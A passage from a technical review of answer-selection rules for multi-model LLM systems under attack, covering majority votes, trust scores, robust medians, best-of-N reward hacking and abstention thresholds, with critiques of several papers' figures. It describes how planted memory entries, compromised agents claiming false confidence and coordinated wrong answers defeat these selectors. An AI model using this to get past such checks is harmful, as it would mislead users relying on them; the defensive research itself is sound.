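There is no comparable evidence for drift. The benchmarks these studies used to compare selectors consist of separate questions, so they cannot test it. Testing whether a drift penalty helps or hurts accuracy would require long conversations with known right answers, including some where the right answer changes the subject or corrects an earlier mistake.

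## Selection when a candidate or a source has been tampered with

On ordinary questions, wrong answers are accidental and often differ from one another, but an attacker can make them match. Each selection rule also gives an attacker a signal to fake: the number of matching answers for a vote, the reported confidence for a confidence rule, and agreement with accepted claims and other candidates for a trust score.

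### What a majority vote guarantees

Suppose a vote has n candidates and an attacker controls f of them. If the other candidates all return the same verdict and outnumber the compromised ones (n − f > f), the attacker cannot change the result. Under these conditions, a vote of three withstands one compromised candidate, and a vote of five withstands two.

This guarantee depends on the sound candidates agreeing, and each compromised candidate reduces the number of mistakes the sound ones can make before the guarantee fails. The table assumes that each sound model is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent and, as the worst case, that all wrong answers are the same.

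| Compromised candidates | Vote of three is right | Vote of five is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 51.2% |

When one of three candidates is compromised, the majority vote is right only if both sound models are right, so it is less accurate than either sound model alone. Correlated errors would help slightly, because the two sound models would be right together more often, but the vote's accuracy still could not exceed 80%.

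### Honest answers in different words

A correct majority can also lose if the selector doesn't count differently worded versions of the same answer together, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. In the earlier museum example, three candidates were worded differently but all meant that the museum was closed, so a count of exact wordings chose the two identical wrong answers.

The test in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses a company assistant that stores policies and past conversations in memory. An ordinary user plants one false policy entry. When someone later asks about that policy, the assistant writes five responses, each based on a different random selection of five memory entries, and a vote decides which response to return.

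On 15 questions, a vote on exact wording returned the planted answer 14 times. A language model labelled the same responses "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and a vote on those labels returned the planted answer only twice. The false claim was specific and appeared in nearly the same words each time, while the honest responses were many different wordings of "I don't know".

The true gap is probably smaller than 14 to 2. Over 450 trials, the vote on labels returned the planted answer 37.8% of the time, and Sharma did not repeat the vote on exact wording over that many trials.

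If a model could reliably label responses "malicious", the system could discard those responses and the vote would be unnecessary. In practice, though, the labelling model would often lack information about the company's true policy. Grouping responses by meaning is a more realistic way to keep honest votes together, because the model only has to detect that two responses give the same answer.

### When most of the candidates are compromised

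*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that if a voting rule uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike, it cannot withstand a compromised majority without losing its protection against a compromised minority.

Suppose three of five agents give the right answer and two give the attacker's wrong answer. A rule that returns the right answer more than half the time in this case must be returning the answer with three votes more than half the time, because it has no other way to tell the two answers apart. If the attacker controls three agents instead, the wrong answer has three votes, so the same rule returns the right answer less than half the time.

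In the paper's experiments, some of the five agents received a private hint that a particular wrong answer was correct. These are the results for three models on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. "Taking turns" is the paper's own method, in which the agents write five solutions together, each a short passage at a time, and a vote picks the answer.

| Model and method | 1 of 5 misled | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
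| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, vote | 97.5% | 96.0% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, taking turns | 98.0% | 96.0% | 87.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout, vote | 98.4% | 98.4% | 80.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout, taking turns | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, vote | 98.4% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, taking turns | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.2% | 83.6% |

The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's vote collapsed once three agents had the misleading hint. The other two models often ignored the hint, so agents given it did not always vote for a wrong answer.

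Across five models and six benchmarks, taking turns was 25.1 points more accurate than voting when most agents were misled, and 0.1 points more accurate when a minority were. An honest agent can correct a mistake before the solution is finished, and later agents read the correction. The method improves the candidates, so it offers little help to a selector that receives finished answers. It also lets misled agents write part of every solution. On algebra questions with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and two misled agents, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 64.1%.

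The proof does not apply to a trust score with a grounding term, because that term depends on the content of an answer. Grounding could in principle lead to the right answer being selected even when two compromised candidates outvote it. But the agreement term makes this less likely, because it raises the scores of the two matching wrong answers.

### When every candidate reads the same false source

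An attacker can also produce a wrong majority without controlling any model. If all the candidate answers draw on the same documents, one false document can make them all wrong. Adding more models to the vote may then only make the wrong answer look better supported.

Text that misleads one model does not always mislead another. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) found that a majority verdict from seven different judge models cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 73.8% to 19.3%. Majority voting most easily stops attacks that exploit the quirks of one model. A plausible false statement is harder to stop, because a model that treats its documents as reliable has no basis for rejecting it.

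Sharma's random selections deal with this problem by giving the candidates different sources. Suppose the assistant finds m relevant entries, t of them false, and each response uses k entries chosen at random. The chance that a response sees no false entry is:

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With one false entry among 20 and five entries per response, p is 75%. If the attacker needs at least three of the five responses to repeat the false entry, and every response whose entries include it does so, the attack succeeds 10.4% of the time. The table compares this calculated limit with measurements from 450 trials per row.

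| False entries among those found | Calculated limit | Measured success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 of 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 of 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 of 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The protection weakens quickly as the share of false entries grows. Even with 20 entries, the limit rises to 40.2% when two are false and to 68.4% when three are.

The limit is also slightly too low because the proof does not count ties as possible wins for the attacker. With three possible labels and five responses, two malicious responses can tie with two others. The omission may help explain why attacks with reworded false entries succeeded slightly more often than the limit in all three small-memory tests (43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%), though each excess was within the margin of error.

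A method can block an attack without giving the right answer. If most of the responses are "I don't know the policy", "neither" wins the vote and the attack counts as blocked. The difference is clearer with a rival method, which has the model answer once with the memory and once without, and returns the answer given without it if the two disagree. In Sharma's test this method let through only 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for the random selections. But the company was fictional, so the model could not know its policies without the memory.

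Signing each entry is a stronger defence when the attacker has no permission to use the assistant. Sharma had the system sign everything stored through the normal route and ignore unsigned entries, which stopped every attack that wrote directly to the memory. Signing did not protect against users who entered false statements through the normal route, because the system signed those too.

### Scoring reliability when candidates can lie

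Weighting votes by confidence helps a little on ordinary questions, but it makes it easy for a compromised candidate to win. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested an earlier method that relies on each agent's reported confidence. "Byzantine" is the computing term for a component that may behave in any way, including lying. The compromised agents in their tests gave answers from a weak model and claimed 100% confidence.

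Lee and colleagues compared this with a method in which agents judge one another:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives the other agents' answers and scores them itself, ignoring any confidence that they claim.
3. From the answers that score below its own, it discards up to a fixed number with the lowest scores.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the agents repeat the exchange.

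The table shows the share of problems that the majority of seven agents got right after six rounds. Every agent could communicate with every other.

| Problems | Compromised agents | Reported confidence | Agents' own scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The strong agents answered about three-quarters of the AIME problems correctly before the exchange, but a single agent with false confidence reduced the group's accuracy to zero.

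This supports part of Jamshidi and colleagues' claim. A selector that relies on candidates' self-reported confidence is easy to defeat, and a rule that makes its own assessment can do much better. But this doesn't show that such a rule beats a vote. Before exchanging answers, all four honest agents were right on every HMMT problem, so a plain vote would have chosen the correct answer each time by four to three. The exchange lowered accuracy to 93.3%, even with the better scoring method.

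The attack was also simple, in that the compromised agents did not try to write answers that would score well with the others. Lee and colleagues also note that an agent that is overconfident in a wrong answer may discard the right ones. They tested only networks of seven and nine agents.

### Taking a robust median

If several models score each candidate, using the median score instead of the average can reduce the influence of a compromised model. Suppose four uncompromised models give an answer 80, 85, 90 and 95, and a compromised one gives it 0. The compromised score lowers the average from 87.5 to 70, but lowers the median only from 87.5 to 85.

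In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) uses the geometric median to combine the scores that several scorers give each answer on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scorers' sets of five scores. The system returns the answer with the highest combined score.

In one worked example, eight honest models scored ten answers to a question. Jo then added compromised scorers that gave the attacker's answer full marks and the honest answers zero. The system still chose a right answer with six compromised scorers, but chose the attacker's answer with seven, even though they were a minority of the 15 scorers.

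On the published scores, a plain average of the totals would have failed with six compromised scorers, so the geometric median withstood only one more than the average. An ordinary median of the totals would have withstood seven. These results come from a single question, so they do not establish which rule is generally best.

The geometric median guarantees that a minority of scorers cannot move the result arbitrarily far. This guarantee is of little use when all scores lie between fixed limits, because an attacker only needs to move the results far enough to change which answer comes first. That distance depends on the honest scores. In the example, the attacker's answer contained an obvious advertisement, and the honest scorers gave it an average of 23 out of 100. A more convincing false answer would need fewer dishonest scorers to come first. Jo notes that the method becomes easier to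 manipulate when honest scores vary widely.

### The GT-MCP experiment

Jamshidi and colleagues tested GT-MCP over 500 turns of conversation with GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. All three models received the same question and the same context at each turn. Of the 500 turns, 328 were normal and 172 included an attack:

- false or hostile material in retrieved documents (40 turns)
- hostile instructions in the user's text (30)
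- false output from a software tool (30)
- gradual steering of the conversation (30)
- planted content that takes effect later (22)
- a compromised model that imitates the others while adding unsupported claims (20)

At most one of the three models was compromised at any turn. Another table in the paper lists 24 turns for the last kind of attack and the same total of 172.

Jamshidi and colleagues report attack success as a share of all 500 turns, which makes every method look safer than it is under attack. The last column below converts their figures to a share of attacked turns, assuming that every success happened in an attacked turn.

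| Method | Success, all turns | Success, attacked turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 17.8% | 52% |
| Majority vote of three models | 9.6% | 28% |
| Filter for suspicious text | 7.4% | 22% |
| Cleaning the retrieved evidence | 5.8% | 17% |
| GT-MCP without drift | 4.5% | 13% |
| GT-MCP without grounding | 3.8% | 11% |
| GT-MCP without agreement | 2.9% | 8% |
| GT-MCP without recovery | 1.6% | 5% |
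| Full GT-MCP | 0% | 0% |

The full system took about 38% more time per token than the vote and about twice as much as a single model.

The vote failed on 48 turns (9.6%). A compromised model was present in at most 24 turns, so at least half of these failures came from other attacks, most of which reached all three models through shared material. The guarantee for a sound majority does not cover these cases. GT-MCP has an advantage here because it keeps new material separate from the claims it has already accepted and counts only the accepted claims as grounding.

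### Whether the results support the claim

Jamshidi and colleagues claim to improve on fluency, confidence and majority vote, but the experiment includes only majority vote. The results from Lee and colleagues provide some evidence on reported confidence. The evidence on fluency is only indirect. In Sharma's tests, well-written false policies always passed a filter that looked for unusual text. This suggests that fluency is a poor defence, but Sharma did not use it to choose among candidates.

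Even the comparison with the vote tests more than the selection rule, because the version of GT-MCP without recovery still restricts which claims can enter the accepted conversation. Its lower success rate could come from choosing better candidates, keeping unsupported claims out of the memory, or both. Testing a vote with the same restrictions would separate the two effects.

The definition of a successful attack also favors GT-MCP. It covers outputs that:

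- get around the system's constraints
- add unsupported claims to the accepted ones
- manipulate a tool
- leak protected information
- cause lasting drift without triggering recovery

GT-MCP's grounding score directly penalizes unsupported claims and its recovery procedure responds to drift, while the vote controls neither. Some of GT-MCP's lead therefore comes from how success is measured, and Jamshidi and colleagues do not break the successes down by type. They also do not describe any independent judge of whether the final answers were harmful.

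The wording of the definition makes this worse, because the paper joins the conditions with "and" when "or" was probably intended. If an attack had to meet all of them, it would count as successful only if it caused drift without recovery. Only two turns in the full system had any noticeable drift, and both triggered recovery, so the 0% would follow from the definition.

None of the 172 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. At that rate, 172 attacks in a row would fail 5% of the time. The test included only 20 turns with a compromised model. None of those attacks succeeded, but their true success rate could be as high as 14%. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Every method faced the same attack schedule, and it is unclear how far the attacks were designed to get past the trust score in particular.

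The paper describes ten runs of 500 turns for each method, but the main results count a single set of 500. Some figures must come from more than one run, because 2.9% and 4.5% of 500 would be 14.5 and 22.5 turns. If no attack succeeded against the full system in any of the ten runs, the 1.7% limit would be lower. However, repeated runs with the same attack schedule are not independent evidence.

### Numbers that do not fit the formulas

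The two high drift values have a median and a maximum of 27.63, so both must be 27.63. This is far above 0.693, the highest possible value of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that the paper defines as drift.

This number is almost exactly −ln(10⁻¹²), which suggests that the drift score may be a simpler measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Programs that calculate this divergence often replace zero shares with a tiny number to keep the result finite. If that number was 10⁻¹² and all the content moved from one group to another, the result would be 27.63. This is an inference, because Jamshidi and colleagues mention small smoothing constants without giving their values. However, they also call the Jensen–Shannon divergence an "alternative" to the drift score they used, which is consistent with this explanation.

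If the inference is right, the measure worked more as an on/off signal than as a scale, and the size of the value means little. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the same change would have scored 13.8.

Drift values as high as these two should have ruled out a candidate unless the weight γ was tiny or the other two candidates had drifted just as far. The second explanation is plausible because all three models received the same tampered input, which was hostile instructions in the user's text on one turn and a false document on the other. If so, the drift term could not have helped the system choose, and only the recovery procedure protected the conversation.

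The reported standard deviation of the drift values is also wrong. With two values at 27.63 and the other 498 near zero, the mean is 0.11, as reported, but the standard deviation is 1.74, not the 0.90 given in the paper.

The reported median trust score, −0.187, is harder to explain. In the trust formula, only drift counts against a candidate, and drift was close to zero in 498 of the 500 turns. Grounding and agreement were positive on average, so nearly all trust scores should be positive.

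The "trust" figures are most likely another quantity, which the paper calls utility and which falls when outputs are risky or the conversation moves away from its ideal state. The median utility is −0.19. Weighting the three models' average utilities by how often GT-MCP selected each model gives −0.294, which is exactly the reported mean for trust. The variance of utility (0.169) also matches the square of the standard deviation of trust (0.411). The program may instead have subtracted a constant or an extra penalty that is missing from the published formula. The paper does not confirm either explanation.

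That variance is impossible, because utility averaged −23.46 in the two high-drift turns, and two such values among 500 force the variance above 2. The attacker's average payoff is listed as 0.001, but the formula gives at most zero when no attack succeeds.

These errors show that the published formulas did not produce all the published numbers, so it is unclear which version of the trust score the experiment tested. The counts of successful attacks may still be correct.

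### What the ablations still suggest

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much the results depend on it. Removing drift monitoring raised attack success the most, to 4.5% of all turns, but it also disabled recovery, which only high drift triggers. Removing recovery alone raised attack success to 1.6%. The drift term's own contribution to selection is therefore probably closer to 2.9 percentage points, the difference between the two results.

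The recovery figures are puzzling in another way. In the full system, every turn with noticeable drift triggered recovery. Without grounding, 7.4% of turns had drift above zero, but only 1.8% triggered recovery. The paper does not give the threshold that would explain the difference.

Removing grounding raised attack success to 3.8%, and removing agreement raised it to 2.9%. The difference of less than one percentage point, or four or five turns in 500, is too small to rank the signals with confidence. The test without agreement may also understate agreement's importance, because agreement still affects the grounding score.

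Still, every ablated version let through less than half as many attacks as the majority vote. The version without agreement is the most informative because it used only the signals that the vote lacks, and attacks on it succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the vote. The difference between 48 successful attacks and 14 or 15 is too large to be due to chance alone, although one success can lead to others in the same conversation. If the counts are sound, checking candidates against accepted claims and limiting what enters the memory can stop many attacks that a vote lets through.

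Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one fixed set of models, that other combinations might behave differently, and that longer conversations might reveal drift too slow to appear in 500 turns. They also call for more work on attacks in which several models are compromised and coordinate their answers. Two coordinated answers out of three would form a majority and could control the agreement score, leaving grounding as the main defence. Agreement averaged 0.419 in this experiment, more than four times the average grounding score, so that defence might be too weak unless α were much larger than β.

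## Testing a selector and deciding when to return no answer

The GT-MCP experiment did not separate the effect of choosing a candidate from the effect of controlling the memory. A developer can isolate the effect of choosing by applying every selection rule to the same stored candidates.

### A test on stored candidates

The test has six steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, generate the candidates once, and save them with the value of every signal.
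2. Split the questions into two parts. Use one part to set the weights and thresholds and to identify the best single model. Keep the other part for the test.
3. On the test part, measure the accuracy of a random pick, the best single model, a majority vote, each signal alone, the combined score and the oracle.
4. Add a majority vote over more responses, so that it uses as much computation as the combined score.
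5. Remove one signal at a time, setting the remaining weights again each time.
6. Repeat the test on a new subject without changing the weights, then with one candidate in each pool replaced by an attacker's answer.

Saving the candidates matters because a model can answer the same request differently from one call to the next. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) compared six methods with a single greedy answer on 60 school word problems, making separate model calls for each method. Each method corrected one problem, the same one every time, and it was the only problem on which identical requests produced different answers. The gains therefore probably came from chance rather than from the methods.

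### How many questions the test needs

Two rules that choose from the same candidates can be told apart only by the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if the new rule gets all of those questions right, there must be at least six of them for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. A selector can beat the majority vote only where the vote is wrong and the pool contains a right answer. Ma and Zhang measured 78.4% accuracy for the vote and 87.7% for the oracle. At those rates, a set of 60 questions would have only five or six where a selector could beat the vote, so even a perfect selector might not produce a significant result.

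Sethi calculates that a test needs 78 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of ten percentage points, 157 for five points, and 800 for one. These figures assume that the new method never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Real selectors sometimes do, so testing them takes more questions.

The test should also record how often the new rule's choice differs from the vote's. Three of Sethi's methods could replace the model's first answer when it looked doubtful, but they never did so on the 60 word problems. Their scores on those problems therefore don't show whether replacing answers would have helped.

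### Reading the results

Suppose five models answer 400 isolated questions about museums. The combined score uses grounding and agreement but not drift, because there is no earlier conversation. Because there are only two signals, the row for each signal alone also shows the effect of removing the other. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Main test | New subject | One candidate corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
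| Random pick | 60% | 55% | 49% |
| Best single model | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| Majority vote, 5 responses | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| Majority vote, 10 responses | 72% | 65% | 63% |
| Agreement alone | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| Grounding alone | 71% | 54% | 70% |
| Combined score | 77% | 62% | 75% |
| Oracle, 5 responses | 88% | 85% | 86% |

On the main test, removing either signal lowers the combined score's result by six or seven points. With both signals, it beats the five-response vote by seven points, out of a possible gain of 18. Its lead over the best single model is only three points, or 12 questions, and the totals alone can't show whether that lead is due to chance. If the combined score corrected 20 of the model's errors and replaced 8 of its right answers with wrong ones, a lead this large would be unlikely without a real difference (p = 0.04). If it corrected 40 and replaced 28, the lead would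 be the same but the evidence for a real difference would be much weaker (p = 0.18).

On the new subject, choosing by grounding is no better than picking at random, and including it makes the combined score worse than majority vote. The system may have poor documents for that subject. Until someone fixes them, the best single model is the better choice.

When one candidate is corrupted, the vote loses eight points and the combined score loses two, so the combined score is more resistant to this attack. The best single model loses nothing only because the attacker replaced a different model's answer. A full test would corrupt each model in turn and count how often the selector returns the attacker's answer.

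### Comparing rules at equal cost

The table includes a vote over ten responses because generating five candidates and checking each once also takes ten calls. In general, N candidates with M checks each take N(1 + M) calls, so five candidates with three checks each would take 20. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts calls this way for verifiers that write out their reasoning.

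Calls also differ in how much computation they take. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate a call's operations as twice the model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens in the prompt and response. For 600 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 1.8 trillion operations. If a verifier with seven billion parameters reads the same text, the total rises to about 10.2 trillion. Five checked responses therefore take about as much computation as 28 unchecked ones. Waiting time must be measured separately because a system can run many checks at once.

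Comparing methods at equal computation can reverse a result. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared a majority vote with a verifier that wrote 32 checks of every solution, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH problems. The verifier looked more efficient when both methods had the same number of solutions, but the vote did better when both had the same small amount of computation. The verifier needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

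The best single model should get the same budget too. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its final answer. Each team had to share its limit among its agents. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions that require several facts.

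| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Several answers and a judge | Debate between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, split among several answers, having a judge choose one scored more than eight points lower than letting a single agent think for longer. At 10,000 tokens the difference almost disappeared, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the question sets, the judge's choice scored 71.9% against the single agent's 69.2%. The models did not have to use all of their tokens. The comparison did not include a majority vote or trust score, so it supports including a single agent in the test but doesn't rank the selectors.

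In one exception, a team of agents that split the task into steps did better than a single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead. Neither change is the same as planting a false statement in a source, so the test still needs its own corrupted candidates.

### Why a larger pool can lead to worse choices

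A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. Suppose an assistant's responses are of three kinds:

- 40% are right and score 0.8.
- 58% are wrong and score 0.5.
- 2% are wrong but score 0.95, because they surround a false claim with copied facts.

This is a good score by most standards, since a right response scores higher than a wrong one in about 97% of pairs. But a selector that returns the highest-scoring response picks a right one only if the pool contains at least one right response and no misleading ones. With N candidates, the probability of meeting both conditions is 0.98^N − 0.58^N.

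| Candidates | A right answer is in the pool | The selector picks a right answer | Average winning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 92% | 84% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 99% | 81% | 0.83 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 36% | 0.90 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 13% | 0.93 |

The winning score keeps rising while accuracy collapses, so someone watching only the scores would think the system was improving. If the wrong answers varied, a majority vote over 100 responses would usually be right here, because the misleading responses would have only about two votes.

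Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the highest-scoring candidate either moves in one direction as the pool grows or reverses exactly once, as in the example, where it rises and then falls.

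Two theoretical results relate the damage to the quality of the score. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model that can be solved exactly. In this model, more samples keep helping when the judge is close to the truth, but with a poor judge, results can get worse beyond a certain number of samples. The same pattern appeared when language models judged answers to school word problems. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a bad case, the loss grows at least in proportion to ε√N until it reaches a fixed level, where ε measures the score's error and N is the number of candidates. Until then, four times as many candidates would double this minimum loss.

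Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with a small Llama model and a reward model. They also tried a remedy in which a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the selector subtracts a multiple of this error from the score. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems and tested it on two other problem sets as well.

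| Questions | Score alone, best pool size | Score alone, 512 candidates | Penalty alone, 512 | Score and penalty, 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the damage on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the penalty did better alone than combined with the reward model's score, so the score was making the choice worse. A developer who tested only the combination would have seen an improvement over the original score and missed this. The very low accuracies on those two sets may also reflect how the test extracted answers.

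### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of candidates. To choose the limit, a tester can save a large pool of candidates for each question, apply the selector to the first 5, 10, 20 and so on, and plot accuracy against the number of candidates. The plot should show where extra candidates start to lower accuracy.

Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for finding that point. Let u be the percentile of a candidate's score among the model's responses, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true quality at that percentile. Then:

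expected quality of the winner = ∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

As N grows, almost all the weight moves to percentiles near 1. The formula needs labelled responses to estimate r(u), and those in the top few percent matter most. In one simulation, the score was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, but with about 50 or more candidates, a tuned rule gave about 10% more true quality than always taking the highest score.

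That tuned rule was soft selection, which chooses candidate i with probability proportional to exp(β × scoreᵢ), so a candidate with an inflated score does not always win. A large β gives nearly the same result as taking the maximum, and β = 0 gives a random pick. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that stays close to the model's usual responses so that extra candidates do no harm.

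In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies in robot control, using a score that resembles a trust score. The score was an equally weighted sum of a safety score and a progress score, and a robot carried out the highest-scoring of up to 75 possible actions. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator that predicted each action's results.

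More candidates still helped on average. Across 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulator, and to 49.8% with an accurate one. The benefit reversed in some groups of tasks. In one group involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed the reversal, so the groups are not typical.

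Even when the selector rejected every action with a predicted safety violation, the number of unsafe actions it chose rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Such a veto cannot catch an unsafe action that is predicted to be safe, just as a grounding threshold cannot stop a false answer with a high grounding score.

Soft selection raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with one kind of simulator error and from 44.5% to 45.8% with another. Khattar and colleagues also refitted the weights on saved cases, adapting a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which sets the weights of a combined score using questions with known answers. In the human-safety group, soft selection reached 86% with the new weights, up from 68% with the old ones. The gain was under two points across a wider set of tasks, and the new weights made results worse with another kind of error.

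### When no candidate is good enough

Jamshidi and colleagues' selection rule returns the candidate with the highest of three trust scores, however low that score is, so it can return a bad answer when all the candidates are bad. High drift can trigger recovery, but low trust by itself does not stop the system from answering.

A selector can abstain when the best score is below a floor. If three candidates have trust scores of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05 and the floor is 0.4, the visitor gets no answer. The selector can also require a minimum trust margin, so that different answers scoring 0.70 and 0.68 count as undecided. This margin should be the gap between the best candidate's score and the highest score among candidates that give a different answer. In the refund example with weights (0.5, 1, 0.5), the winning "30 days" candidate is only 0.05 ahead of the next candidate, which also answers "30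 days". Its lead over "14 days" is 0.275.

The right floor for the trust score depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer has a value of 1, no answer has a value of 0 and a wrong answer has a value of −L, answering is better on average than not answering when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, that chance must exceed 80%. The developer has to measure how often answers at each trust score are right, because a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance.

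Generating new candidates until one passes a check is not a safe alternative. Suppose each response is right with probability p, and the check accepts every right response and a share f of wrong ones. The first accepted response is then right with this probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a test passes every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, and each attempt has probability p of being correct. With f = 5%, an answer that passes has an 83% chance of being correct when p is 20%, but only 29% when p is 2%. More attempts don't change either figure. An answer that passes only after many failures is also more likely to come from a hard question, where p is low. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong answers have a cost, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten. If none of those attempts passes,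 the system should abstain.

### Raising the voting threshold

Voting can also return no answer when fewer than a minimum number of answers match. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) prove that raising this minimum can never increase the share of all questions answered correctly, because it only withholds answers. Raising it can still make the returned answers more reliable.

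The table shows the trade-off for ten votes. It assumes that each response has a 60% chance of being right, a 30% chance of giving the same tempting wrong answer, and a 10% chance of giving some other wrong answer that never wins the vote.

| Votes required | Right | Wrong | No answer | Returned answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than any other answer | 81% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
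| At least 6 | 63% | 5% | 32% | 93% |
| At least 8 | 17% | 0.2% | 83% | 99% |

The threshold works much less well when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If each sample has a 70% chance of giving that wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one, requiring eight of ten votes still returns the wrong answer 38% of the time and almost never returns the right one.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues used stricter thresholds to raise the accuracy of returned answers from 61% to 88% on multiplication problems. They also had a small Llama model extract facts from 500 heart-surgery reports. For the severity of a leaking heart valve, the accuracy of returned answers rose from 70% to 93%. A hospital could have a person read the reports that got no answer, but how much work this saves depends on how many there are.

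### Setting a threshold on held-out data

A threshold that looks good on the tuning questions can fail on new ones. Suppose 100 tuning answers score above a threshold and 8 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, but a 90% upper confidence limit is about 13%, so the threshold does not reliably keep errors below 10%. With 5 errors instead of 8, the limit would be below 10%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns this idea into a guarantee for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the error rate among the accepted judgments, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the question goes to a stronger model. If every model's confidence is too low, the system abstains.

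They tested it on summaries with 500 labelled examples, a target of 90% agreement with people, and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Way of setting the threshold | Judgments returned | Splits that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust GPT-4's confidence as stated by its probabilities | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Lowest threshold that met the target on GPT-4's labelled examples | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Upper confidence limit, with escalation | 55.7% | 90.8% |

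The method using the confidence limit had nearly twice the success rate of the simple threshold and returned only slightly fewer judgments. However, the two methods used different sets of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit.

The guarantee applies only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. It does not hold if an attacker changes the sources after calibration. A better answering model can also invalidate the threshold, because its wrong answers may be more convincing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring the checkers' error rates again whenever the answering model changes. Adding judges is not a substitute, since judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

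### Doubting an answer and repairing it

Instead of abstaining, a system can replace a doubtful answer with a new one. Sethi shows that a signal can be excellent at finding errors but useless for correcting them. In one method tested, a small model answered a request and then three rewordings of it. If fewer than half of the new answers matched the original, the system replaced the original with a fresh sample.

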